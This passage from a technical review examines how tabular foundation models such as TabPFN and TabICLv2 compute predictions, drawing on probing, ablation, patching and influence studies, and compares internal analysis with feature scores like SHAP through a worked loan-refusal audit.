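The vote fails in TabICLv2 and the class average fails in TabPFN v2, yet the two models chose the same class for 93% of query rows. They are a real example of two programs that produce nearly the same outputs through different steps. Nobody could have detected that difference from their accuracy on ordinary rows.

Nearest neighbours and a new linear readout did slightly better than the class average, so the comparison doesn't show that TabICLv2 uses the class average. All three methods work when rows of the same class have similar vectors, and the safest conclusion is probably just that TabICLv2's vectors have this property. The choice of layer may also explain part of the collapse in TabPFN v2. Biloš and colleagues computed its class averages at the last layer, where even a linear probe scored only 0.60.

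### Do the rules predict failures?

A rule is more useful if it predicts mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Biloš and colleagues designed two changes to the data for this purpose and settled the details before running any model.

Hub poisoning flips the labels of the most central 15% of context rows, those with many other rows close to them. If the model takes a weighted vote, wrong labels on these few rows should spoil many predictions. In the example with three borrowers, changing A's label to "repaid" would reduce the applicant's predicted risk from 0.38 to 0.

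Rank warping replaces each value in a column with its rank. Incomes of €1,000, €1,100 and €9,000 become 1, 2 and 3. This keeps the order but discards the distances between values, so it should worsen the predictions of a model that compares rows by distance. For comparison, a third change replaces values with their cube roots, which distorts distances more smoothly.

Biloš and colleagues fitted XGBoost and an ordinary neural network to the same altered data. The table shows how far accuracy changed on 24 tables, in percentage points:

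| Change to the data | TabPFN v2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Ordinary neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub labels flipped | −3.9 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Values replaced by ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −7.6 |
| Values replaced by cube roots | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −4.8 | 0.0 |

TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 lost more performance than the ordinary network when hubs had wrong labels and when ranks replaced values. Biloš and colleagues conclude that the readouts cause these weaknesses. Replacing values with ranks barely affected Mitra, which they attribute to an initial step that already converts values to quantiles.

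XGBoost's results make this conclusion doubtful. It doesn't vote over similar rows or use class averages, but its performance fell more than any foundation model's under hub poisoning and almost as much as TabPFN v2's under rank warping. Wrong labels at hubs seem to harm many kinds of model. Biloš and colleagues tried eight changes, but they didn't test flipping the same number of labels at random, which would have shown whether targeting hubs matters.

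The result for ranks is also suspicious. A tree splits on thresholds, so stretching or squeezing a column should hardly affect it. XGBoost lost no points when values were replaced by their cube roots, but it lost 7.6 when they were replaced by ranks, so ranking must have damaged something besides distances. Ranking gives different ranks to equal values, and if the context and query rows were ranked separately, their values would also no longer be comparable. On 16 tables with categorical columns, where equal values are common, the losses were much larger, at 17 points for TabPFN v2 and 21 for TabICLv2.

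The rules predicted that these changes would do harm, but they haven't yet predicted a failure that is clearly specific to the models they describe.

### Where no simple rule fits

The vote matches TabPFN v2's predictions less closely as the number of classes grows. Its average correlation with the model's probabilities was 0.93 for two classes and 0.80 for ten. On several tables of handwritten digits, it was between 0.71 and 0.76. Biloš and colleagues suggest that the small networks in layers 9 to 11 supply what the vote leaves out.

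No simple rule reproduced TabICLv2 when it predicted numbers. The model explained 80% of the variance in the labels, but a linear probe explained at most 6% at any layer. The average label of the ten context rows nearest by the model's final vectors had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's predictions. It explained only 57% of the variance in the labels, so the model does something useful with its vectors beyond averaging neighbours' labels. TabPFN v2 is easier to describe in regression, because the vote's correlation with the model's predictions was between 0.80 and 0.97 on nine of ten tables. On the tenth, the model had learned nothing.

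Mitra also behaves roughly like a vote, with a correlation of 0.89. Biloš and colleagues don't count the vote as faithful to Mitra because it is 4.5 points less accurate than the model. But the gap for TabPFN v2 is slightly larger on the same tables. Judged by the same average, the vote would fail for TabPFN v2 too, so readers shouldn't rely much on the difference between the two verdicts.

### How far does similarity extend?

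When a model predicts by averaging the labels of similar rows, how similar those rows should be depends on how quickly the label changes with the features. If the risk of default changes slowly with age, borrowers ten years older than the applicant are informative, but if it changes rapidly, only borrowers of almost the same age are. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, looked for a representation of this rate of change.

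They gave seven networks simple waves to predict. Each table had one feature *t* and the label

$$y = \sin(2\pi f t + \varphi),$$

with a frequency *f* between 0.5 and 5 and a random starting point φ. Four of the networks were released models: TabPFN-2.5, TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabSwift. Sharma and colleagues trained the other three themselves. Two learned from artificial curves built from a few frequencies. The last, a small version of TabPFN called nanoTabPFN, learned only from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and contain no waves.

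They averaged each network's final vectors over the query rows and trained a linear probe to predict *f*. The probe explained 95% of the variance for nanoTabPFN and at least 97% for the others. The same probe worked for waves it hadn't seen, each supplied as a separate context. The coefficient probes in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* failed at this, so TabPFN may represent some properties of a table consistently even if it doesn't represent coefficients that way.

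With random weights as a control, the linear probe explained only 9% of the variance for nanoTabPFN. For one of the networks trained on curves, random weights reduced the figure from nearly 100% to 18%, but a larger probe still explained at least 99%, presumably by computing the frequency itself.

To test whether the networks use this information, Sharma and colleagues replaced part of the hidden vectors for a wave A with the corresponding part for another wave B. Instead of the restoration score, they measured

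$$\mathrm{CE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_{\text{patched}}, \hat y_B)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_A, \hat y_B)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions. CE is 1 if the patched predictions match those for B and 0 if they are as far from them as before.

Each vector in the larger nanoTabPFN has 192 numbers. Sharma and colleagues found the main directions in which the vectors vary and ranked them by their correlation with frequency. Patching the top 16 gave an average CE of 0.68, so 32% of the squared difference remained. Patching 16 random directions gave 0.06, and patching the 16 least correlated with frequency gave 0.01. In one of the networks trained on curves, patching just two of 128 directions gave 0.59, compared with 0.02 for two random ones.

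The network clearly uses the information in those 16 directions, but it is less clear that this information is frequency. Two waves with different frequencies usually also have different starting points, and the same directions may carry both frequency and starting point. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because 16 of them contain on average only a twelfth of the variance in the vectors, while the directions most related to frequency probably include some of those that vary most. A harder test would be to patch directions that vary just as much but are unrelated to frequency.

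Real tables have no known frequency, so Sharma and colleagues tested only whether a small set of directions in the hidden vectors accounts for most of the effect of replacing those vectors. For each of eight pairs of real datasets with 5 to 499 features, they ran TabPFN-2.5 on one dataset and patched in hidden values from a run whose context came from the other. They chose the 64 directions in which the vectors varied most, without using any labels. After a middle layer, these directions accounted for 85% to 95% of the effect of replacing the whole vectors in seven pairs, and 59% in the pair with 499 features. Random sets of 64 directions accounted for 6% to 35%.

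In a control, the second context had the same rows as the first but shuffled labels. The 64 directions also carried 93% of the effect in this case. They therefore transmit the context's influence whether or not its labels are related to its features. This identifies the directions through which context rows affect predictions, but it doesn't show what information those directions carry.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to turn hidden vectors into a formula that works outside the network. A Gaussian process is a standard method of prediction that relies on a kernel, a function *k*(τ) that says how strongly the labels of two rows are related when their features differ by τ. They trained a decoder to read the main frequencies μ, their spreads σ and, when it had several curves to work from, their weights *w* from one of their own networks. The kernel is then

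$$k(\tau) = \sum_q w_q\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_q^2\tau^2}\cos(2\pi\mu_q\tau).$$

For a wave with a frequency of 2, the decoded kernel is a slowly fading cosine that repeats every 0.5 units, so rows 0.5 units apart should have similar labels and rows 0.25 units apart should have opposite ones.

The error in the decoded kernel rose from 0.006 to 0.519 on one family of smooth curves when the decoder was given hidden vectors from an untrained network, so the decoder relies on something the network has learned. But a decoder trained directly on the raw data did equally well when its training worked, so the network may not compute the kernel itself. Predictions made with the decoded kernel also had between 1.1 and 2.8 times the squared error of the network's own predictions for all five families of curves. The decoder has worked only on a small network trained on artificial curves, not on TabPFN.

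### Which heads matter for a product?

A vote describes how a network uses the labels of similar rows, but the network might combine columns by something like multiplication before it compares rows. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta and colleagues looked for the parts of TabPFN-2.5 that combine columns. The TabPFN-2.5 regression model has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention across columns.

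They used two tasks with independent, normally distributed features. One was *ab* + *c*. The other had 50 features and the label

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} x_i x_j = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{50} x_i\Big)^2 .$$

They removed one head at a time in one layer at a time. The table shows the largest change in the output for each head, in standard deviations:

| Head | *ab* + *c* | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
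| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2 had the largest effect on both tasks, but at layer 0 in one and layer 16 in the other. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute this shift to the greater complexity of the second task, but warn that two tasks aren't enough to establish it. Head 2 at layer 0 was still important in the 50-feature task, where removing it changed the output by 0.066, almost as much as removing head 2 at layer 16.

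These effects are all small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so no single head is indispensable for the product. Patching gave yet another set of results. For *ab* + *c*, restoring head 2 helped most at layer 6, not layer 0, and the best results for the three heads were nearly equal. In the 50-feature task, restoring a late head's clean values sometimes moved the output further from the correct one.

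Gupta and colleagues also removed the attention output for one vector at a time. They label the three feature vectors *a*, *b* and *c*. Removing the first two changed the prediction by 37% and 39%, and removing the third changed it by 1%, which they attribute to *c* being merely added. This is hard to believe, since *c* accounts for half of the variance in the label. The paper's appendix indicates that the vectors can't correspond to *a*, *b* and *c*. Preprocessing turns the three columns into seven by adding a transformed copy of each and a column that fingerprints the row, and TabPFN-2.5 then packs them into vectors in groups of three. The third vector probably contains only the fingerprint, which would explain why removing its output had so little effect.

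### Why steering failed

Researchers can sometimes change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its hidden vectors, a method called steering. Gupta and colleagues tried to find such a direction for multiplication. They ran TabPFN-2.5 on rows of *ab* + *c* and on the same rows with *b* set to 0, subtracted the second set of hidden vectors from the first, and averaged the differences over 512 rows. They then added multiples of this average to the hidden vectors of 256 new rows.

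Using the direction didn't reduce the error, and random directions did equally well. An independent estimate from other rows pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 is identical), so the direction wasn't pure noise. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN has no fixed direction for a task, because it works out the task from the context rows each time.

That may be true, but the experiment would probably have failed anyway. Suppose the network stored the product perfectly, as *ab* along one direction *u*. Setting *b* to 0 would remove *ab* times *u* from each row. Since *ab* averages 0, these differences would cancel out when averaged. The average difference was about 300 times smaller than the differences for single rows. Even without this cancellation, adding the same vector to every row couldn't turn *c* into *ab* + *c*, because each row needs a different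 correction. A fairer test would move each row along *u* by an amount that depends on its own *a* and *b*.

### A task with a known best method

It is easier to look for a computation when the researcher knows what the right one would be. Aßmann, in *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects*, chose a task for which the best possible method is known exactly. Each row is a point in a plane, and a straight line at some angle separates the two classes. The best method estimates the line from the context rows and then checks which side of it the query point is on:

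$$\text{score} = x^{*}\cdot \hat n - \hat\theta .$$

Here *n̂* is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the line, and θ̂ is the line's distance from the origin along that vector. If *n̂* = (0.6, 0.8) and θ̂ = 1, the point (1, 1) scores 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The sign of the score determines the predicted class.

*ConTextTab* (2025) introduced the model in this study, a 12-layer tabular foundation model that gives each cell its own vector, so the two coordinates can be followed separately. Aßmann patched hidden values at the boundaries between attention steps and found that attention across rows extracts both *n̂* and θ̂ from the context in a single step of the first layer. This step requires all twelve heads. Attention across columns then gradually computes where the query point lies relative to the line, and the last three layers account for 0.588 of the measured causal effect.

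A model that votes compares the applicant with past borrowers at the end of its computation, while ConTextTab seems to summarise the borrowers as a boundary at the start and then apply it to the applicant. This difference could come from the model or from the task, since the boundary in Aßmann's task is a straight line in two dimensions, which two numbers can describe, and German Credit has no such summary. Running TabPFN v2 on Aßmann's task would help separate these possibilities.

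Gupta and colleagues and Aßmann each describe their work, to their knowledge, as the first causal study of a tabular foundation model.

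## Do internal explanations have the same weaknesses as feature scores?

The causal studies of tabular networks replace something inside the model and measure how the output changes. Permutation importance does the same with a column of the table, so internal analysis might share its faults.

### Shuffling a column and swapping a vector

For feature *j*, permutation importance is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}),\, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X),\, Y)\big].$$

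Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of patching a component *e* in nearly the same way:

$$S_e = \mathbb{E}\big[m(x,\, h_e(x'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(x,\, h_e(x))\big].$$

Here *h*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) is the component's value for the input *x*, and *x′* is another input. The function *m* is any measure of the output when the network runs on *x* with the component held at the given value. (This version puts a foreign value into a normal run. The restoration score puts a clean value into a corrupted run.)

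If the component is the vector that first represents the applicant's balance, *x′* is a random borrower's row, and *m* is the prediction error, then the two formulas are identical. Permutation importance is therefore activation patching at the network's input. Patching deeper in the network uses the same procedure, but it can also replace quantities that aren't columns, such as the product *ab*.

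### The replacement value

To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its value, usually with zero, its average, or its value for another input. The choice affects the component's importance score. Suppose a network predicts perfectly, and its output is the sum of other terms and a component with mean μ and variance σ². Replacing the component raises the mean squared error by μ² + σ² with zero, by σ² with the average, and by 2σ² with the value for a random input. A component that always equals 5 carries no information about the applicant, but it would score 25 with zero and 0 with the other two replacements.

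Results from language models fit this arithmetic. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from replacing units' activations with zeros to the damage from replacing them with their averages. The two measures had correlations of about 0.99 in most of the models, where the average activations are close to zero, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, where they often are not.

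The choice of replacement values matters more when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models and not the TabPFN paper with a similar name, tested this by keeping only the components it had identified as important. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the other components were replaced with zeros, and in 3% when they were replaced with values from other inputs. When the important components were instead removed from an otherwise intact model, the results for all three replacements were within seven points of one another.

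The replacement value also affects which components researchers find. A circuit is a small set of components and connections meant to account for some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard looked for the circuit that a small Llama model uses to complete a range of years with a later year. They found 28 connections when they used averages as replacements, and 16 of those 28 when they used values from corrupted inputs. When they kept the corrupted inputs but combined scores across examples by median instead of sum, they found 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

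### Hidden states that never occur

Patching can create hidden states that no input produces, just as shuffling a column can create a record of a pregnant man. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the hidden states of one class fill a disc of radius 1, with coordinates measured from its centre. Copying the second coordinate of the state (0, 1) into the state (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. In two dimensions, patching single coordinates always stays inside the region only if the region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states after three common kinds of intervention on language models.

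An unnatural state does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate a pathway that real inputs never use, and the network may give the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. To test whether researchers would notice, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. After each of 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them.

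When the task was to choose "he" or "she", two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural states were worse than chance at detecting patches that succeeded by the wrong route. The states those patches produced were, if anything, closer to natural ones. A better test restricted later neurons to their ranges in ordinary runs and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron had an ordinary value and only the combination was unusual, which is also how shuffled rows in a table are unrealistic.

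Experiments with planted pathways show what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often it happens in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on a grammar task. Liu and Chen had trained that intervention to produce the desired answer without using the most obvious directions. Both figures could be too low, because the test can miss unusual combinations of neuron activations.

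### Two components with the same signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small circuit with two redundant components. The input *X* is 0 or 1, where 1 could mean that the applicant has a low balance. Components *A* and *B* each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

| Set to 0 | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
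| *A* | 0 | 1 |
| *B* | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component changes nothing, so each has an ablation score of 0. LOCO also gives a score of 0 to each of two identical income columns, but only after refitting the model, whereas the ablation scores here are 0 without refitting. If the output were instead the average of *A* and *B*, removing *A* would halve it when *X* = 1, so ablation would detect a component that LOCO misses.

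Restoration gives the opposite result for the original circuit. If a researcher runs the network with *X* = 0 and copies in *A* from a run with *X* = 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. *A* therefore has a restoration score of 1, and so does *B*. The Shapley rule would give each of them ½, just as conditional SHAP gives each of two copied columns half of their combined credit.

Components that follow one another can also each receive full credit. Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels of ten tables, which reduced TabPFN v2's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497. Restoring the clean values at just one layer, whether the first, sixth or tenth, returned the accuracy to 0.874, so the test didn't show where in the network the computation happens.

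Redundancy also allows several explanations of the small circuit. *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together each reproduce every output, and preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between *A* and *B*. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 when *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation that mentions only *B* fails to predict. The same test on *B* rules out *A* alone, so only the explanation with both components remains.

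This test works by creating a state that never occurs in normal operation, with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0. Marginal SHAP values similarly distinguish models with copied columns by separating values that always go together. The unnatural state is harmless in this circuit because the circuit has nothing else to activate. In a large network, a researcher who separates two redundant components risks activating a hidden pathway like those that Liu and Chen planted.

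### Does the rest of the network compensate?

Researchers have often seen self-repair, in which later components apparently make up for a removed one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer of a language model increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of self-repair to a few neurons and suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

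Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components were working all along. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output and a later one always subtracts 40% of what the first adds. The output is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the first component makes both contributions 0, so the output falls by only 3. The later component seems to have helped by rising from −2 to 0, but it followed the same rule throughout.

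They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it carries no information about the answer, to −1, its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They modelled the contribution of each later unit *r* as

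$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the units' contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted their contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

These new values lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have matched them equally well. Ahmad and colleagues also selected units that directly promote or suppress words such as "true", so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to the rest of the network. Still, varying the signal gradually is a better test than deleting it. TabPFN v2 often recovers when researchers skip a middle layer, but this doesn't show whether the recovery comes from a permanent counterweight or from a backup that switches on.

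### How many explanations fit one network?

Exact SHAP values are unique for a given model, row and value function, but many different circuits can reproduce the same model's outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a toy network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the outputs perfectly, and each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

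They also started from two different algorithms for the task and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of each algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Many of the 85 circuits probably differ by only a few connections, so the count exaggerates the disagreement. But the two algorithms are different accounts of how the network computes, and both passed a strict test. Spare capacity increased the number of circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a separate experiment, training one network on more tasks reduced the number of interpretations, but adding tasks beyond four didn't reduce it further.

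Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested whether repeated searches agree. They resampled the same examples 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. With fresh datasets the overlap was 79%, so some of the instability may come from resampling, which repeats some examples and omits others.

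Li and Subramani (2026) compared two fast approximations to patching on six tasks and five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The components the two methods selected for the same task overlapped by only 23%. One method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

Different circuits may nevertheless describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that copied sequences of common or rare words. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but they worked on both. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their procedure, Makou and colleagues also applied it to small networks that used separate components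 for two rules, and it detected the difference. Because much of any single circuit may be accidental, a researcher should report what repeated searches have in common.

### Explanations of random networks

A method that finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights may be describing the data or the method itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper trains probes on the language model BERT, and on 100 copies with random weights, to recognise whether film reviews are positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies.

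A second experiment looked for geographic information in a small Pythia model. The model's input vectors for place names already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and about 38% could still be explained after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did better, but a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have given them credit for information that was already in the input. Probes for a tabular model's columns have the same problem.

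Sparse autoencoders also need this comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models and on randomised copies. Another language model described when individual autoencoder entries were active, and the scores measured how well these descriptions identified new examples. Scores for trained and random networks were often similar. In later layers, entries became less tied to single words in the trained networks but not in the random ones, a difference the scores did not capture.

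In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

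Some internal measures do distinguish trained models from models with random weights. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of a component's input entries affect each output entry, and finds consistently fewer in trained language models than in random ones. Among the tabular studies, the frequency probes mostly passed a random-weight control, but the arithmetic probes had no such control.

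### Weaknesses that feature scores don't have

Internal analysis needs the weights, so an outside auditor of Seldon+ would have to rely on whatever Neuralk-AI chose to report.

The results may also mean nothing to people. Unlike a column, a hidden direction has no name until somebody proposes one, so telling the applicant that direction 17 raised her risk would explain nothing to her.

Choosing larger or smaller parts to study doesn't solve this. In Li and Subramani's experiments on language models, neither size gave parts that were both stable enough and specific enough to name after a job they do. With heads and layers, about 89% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, but removing one task's circuit harmed other tasks almost as much. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of a typical example's circuit recurred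 that often.

A finding from internal analysis may also apply to only one context or version. Probes for coefficients failed to carry over between separate tables, and the head with the largest effect in TabPFN-2.5 was in different layers for two tasks. An analysis of TabPFN v2's column vectors wouldn't transfer to TabPFN-3, which has no column vectors in its main layers. A bank would also have to recalculate its SHAP values after a model update, but it could use the same program, and the meaning of a feature such as "balance" wouldn't change.

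### Controls and predictions

The usual reply is that researchers can test internal explanations by experiment. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

Controls make such evidence much more convincing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads selected for their role in school mathematics problems. Replacing them with zeros reduced performance by about 41%, and replacing them with averages reduced it by 36%. Removing five random heads reduced it by only 6%. For probes, a researcher can repeat the analysis on random networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random networks does, the p-value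 is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The problem of choosing a replacement value also has a remedy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether a circuit keeps working across a continuous range of replacement values, limited to those that slightly altered inputs can produce.

Among internal explanations of tabular models, the attention vote that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFN v2 comes closest to the textbook's standard, because it passed an ablation test and roughly matches the model's predictions. But patching didn't single out its layer, and they didn't test a network that kept only the vote's attention.

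These checks are a good answer to the objection that internal explanations are made up after the fact, but they do less to address non-uniqueness, because several circuits can pass all of them. Requiring methods to agree helps only if the methods fail for different reasons. A probe and a patch on the same vector usually do, since a probe can find information the model doesn't use, while a patch can create unnatural states. Two kinds of ablation are less independent, because both can miss a component if other parts of the model do the same job.

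Feature scores can be tested in much the same way, with less effort. An analyst can add a column of random numbers as a control, or predict the output for a changed row and then run the model. These tests can't make up for information that a score lacks. For flexible enough models, no rule for reading SHAP values reliably predicts whether a small change in a feature will raise or lower the output. A curve of accumulated local effects does predict the effects of small changes, and the bank can check those predictions without seeing the model's weights.

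But no test of inputs and outputs could show that the redundant circuit has two copies of its signal, because a network with only *A* would give the same output for every *X*. The difference would appear only if a developer later altered or removed *A*, for example to make the network smaller.

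## Can feature scores and internal analysis be used together?

A bank could use both feature scores and internal analysis on the same refused application, since they explain different things. But no published study seems to have given people both for one tabular model and measured which helps more with a task, such as predicting the model's output or finding a faulty column. The closest studies either compare the two on artificial tables or test internal analysis against a black-box method that scores rows instead of columns.

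### Scores and attention on the same model

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, ran TabPFN on tables whose informative features were known. The first had 1,500 training rows, two informative features and six random ones. In the last layer, attention concentrated on the two informative features. SHAP values were large for the same two and negligible for the rest, and both methods ranked the same feature first. The attention maps also showed that attention focused on the label early on and shifted to the informative features later. But for identifying which features mattered, the maps added nothing to the SHAP values.

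The second, harder test had 512 features, including nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. With eight of these transformed features, one informative feature dropped out of the top two by SHAP value, and attention also shifted towards the transformed features, but the model's AUC stayed high. Both methods may have described the model correctly, since it can get the same information from the transformed features, but either could have misled a developer looking for the columns that generated the label. Agreement between a feature score and an internal measure is therefore weak evidence that either shows which features matter outside the model.

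### Why context rows need explaining too

*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) points out that once the context rows *D* are fixed, TabPFN is mathematically no different from any other fitted model. Feature scores therefore work on it, but they usually hold *D* fixed, so they don't measure how any past borrower in *D* affects the prediction.

Past borrowers also shape a tree ensemble's predictions, but the bank would have to retrain the ensemble to see the effect of changing one label. With an in-context model, it can edit the label and run the model again. The context may also change for practical reasons, for example if the bank samples its past loans to save memory. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) reports that different random contexts of the same size give different predictions, and that accuracy varies less between samples as contexts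 grow. An applicant near the threshold could be refused with one sample and accepted with another, with no change to her own row.

Good average performance doesn't rule this out. Hu and Ghelichi flipped up to 35% of the labels at random in an artificial table without reducing TabPFN's AUC. Biloš and colleagues gave wrong labels to central context rows, which lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 4 percentage points, but some people's predictions still became wrong.

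Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, use hidden representations to estimate how much each context row matters. The direct method is to remove each row in turn and run the model again. TICDA instead runs the model once, reads a hidden vector *m* for every row, and fits a linear model that predicts the labels from these vectors. Let *r* be the linear model's error on a row, and let *H* = *M*ᵀ*M* + λ*I*, where the rows of *M* are the context vectors and λ limits the size of the weights. The influence of context row *i* on row *q* is

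$$s_{iq} = (m_q^{\top} H^{-1} m_i)\,(r_q^{\top} r_i).$$

The first factor measures how similar the two vectors are, allowing for how the context vectors vary. If they are similar, the score is positive when the linear model errs in the same direction on both rows, because giving row *i* more weight would then reduce the error on row *q*. A row has a large influence on itself when its label conflicts with the pattern in the other rows, which may mean the label is wrong.

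Benihaddadene and colleagues tested this on 38 tables with 20% of the labels corrupted. They measured the probability that a corrupted row ranked above a correct one. For TabICLv2, it was 0.89 with TICDA, which is an internal analysis, and 0.80 with actual removal, which is a black-box test. For TabDPT, another foundation model, it was 0.88 with TICDA and 0.90 with removal. TICDA took two to three seconds, and removal took at least a hundred times as long.

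The influence formula is less reliable for explaining one applicant's prediction. In TabICLv2, self-influence correlated at 0.67 with the effects of actual removal, but influence on other rows correlated at only 0.33. The formula also needs the error on row *q*, which the bank can't calculate for a new applicant because her outcome is unknown. The bank could instead calculate how row *i* would move the linear model's prediction for her, which is −(*m*<sub>q</sub>ᵀ*H*⁻¹*m*<sub>i</sub>)*r*<sub>i</sub>, but it would have to check this against the effects of actual removal.

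Row scores from one model can also improve another model whose weights are secret. Benihaddadene and colleagues ranked context rows using TabICLv2 and removed the worst 20% from the context of TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy averaged over the classes, rose from 59.0% to 65.0%. Removing random rows lowered it to 58.3%.

### Auditing one refusal

Suppose the bank uses TabPFN v2 with 1,000 past loans as context and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.35. The average prediction is 0.30, and the applicant's is 0.38. These numbers are invented.

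The auditor starts with marginal SHAP values, because the question is about the program. They are +0.05 for the applicant's balance, +0.04 for her time in the job, +0.01 for age, 0 for income and −0.02 for the size of the loan. These add up to the gap of 0.08. The balance and the job have the largest values, so the auditor looks at them first. With five columns, the auditor could have skipped this step and tested them all, but with 200 columns a shortlist would save a lot of work. LOCO scores for the whole table are also worth calculating, in case the model relies on an objectionable column for other applicants.

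The SHAP values don't show what would have changed the decision, so the auditor queries the model directly:

| Change to the applicant's row | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Balance of €2,000 instead of €150 | 0.30 |
| Three years in the job instead of one | 0.37 |
| Both of these changes | 0.22 |
| Income of €2,600 instead of €2,100 | 0.34 |

A longer time in the job would hardly have helped on its own, despite its high SHAP value. She would have got the loan with a higher income, even though income had a SHAP value of zero. Changing balance and job together reduces the risk by 0.16, but changing them separately reduces it by only 0.08 and 0.01 respectively, so the model combines these columns. The auditor could test every column and every pair of columns, with one new value per column, by running 15 altered rows in a single pass. The auditor could also have found the combination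 with SHAP interaction values, but that would have taken more computation.

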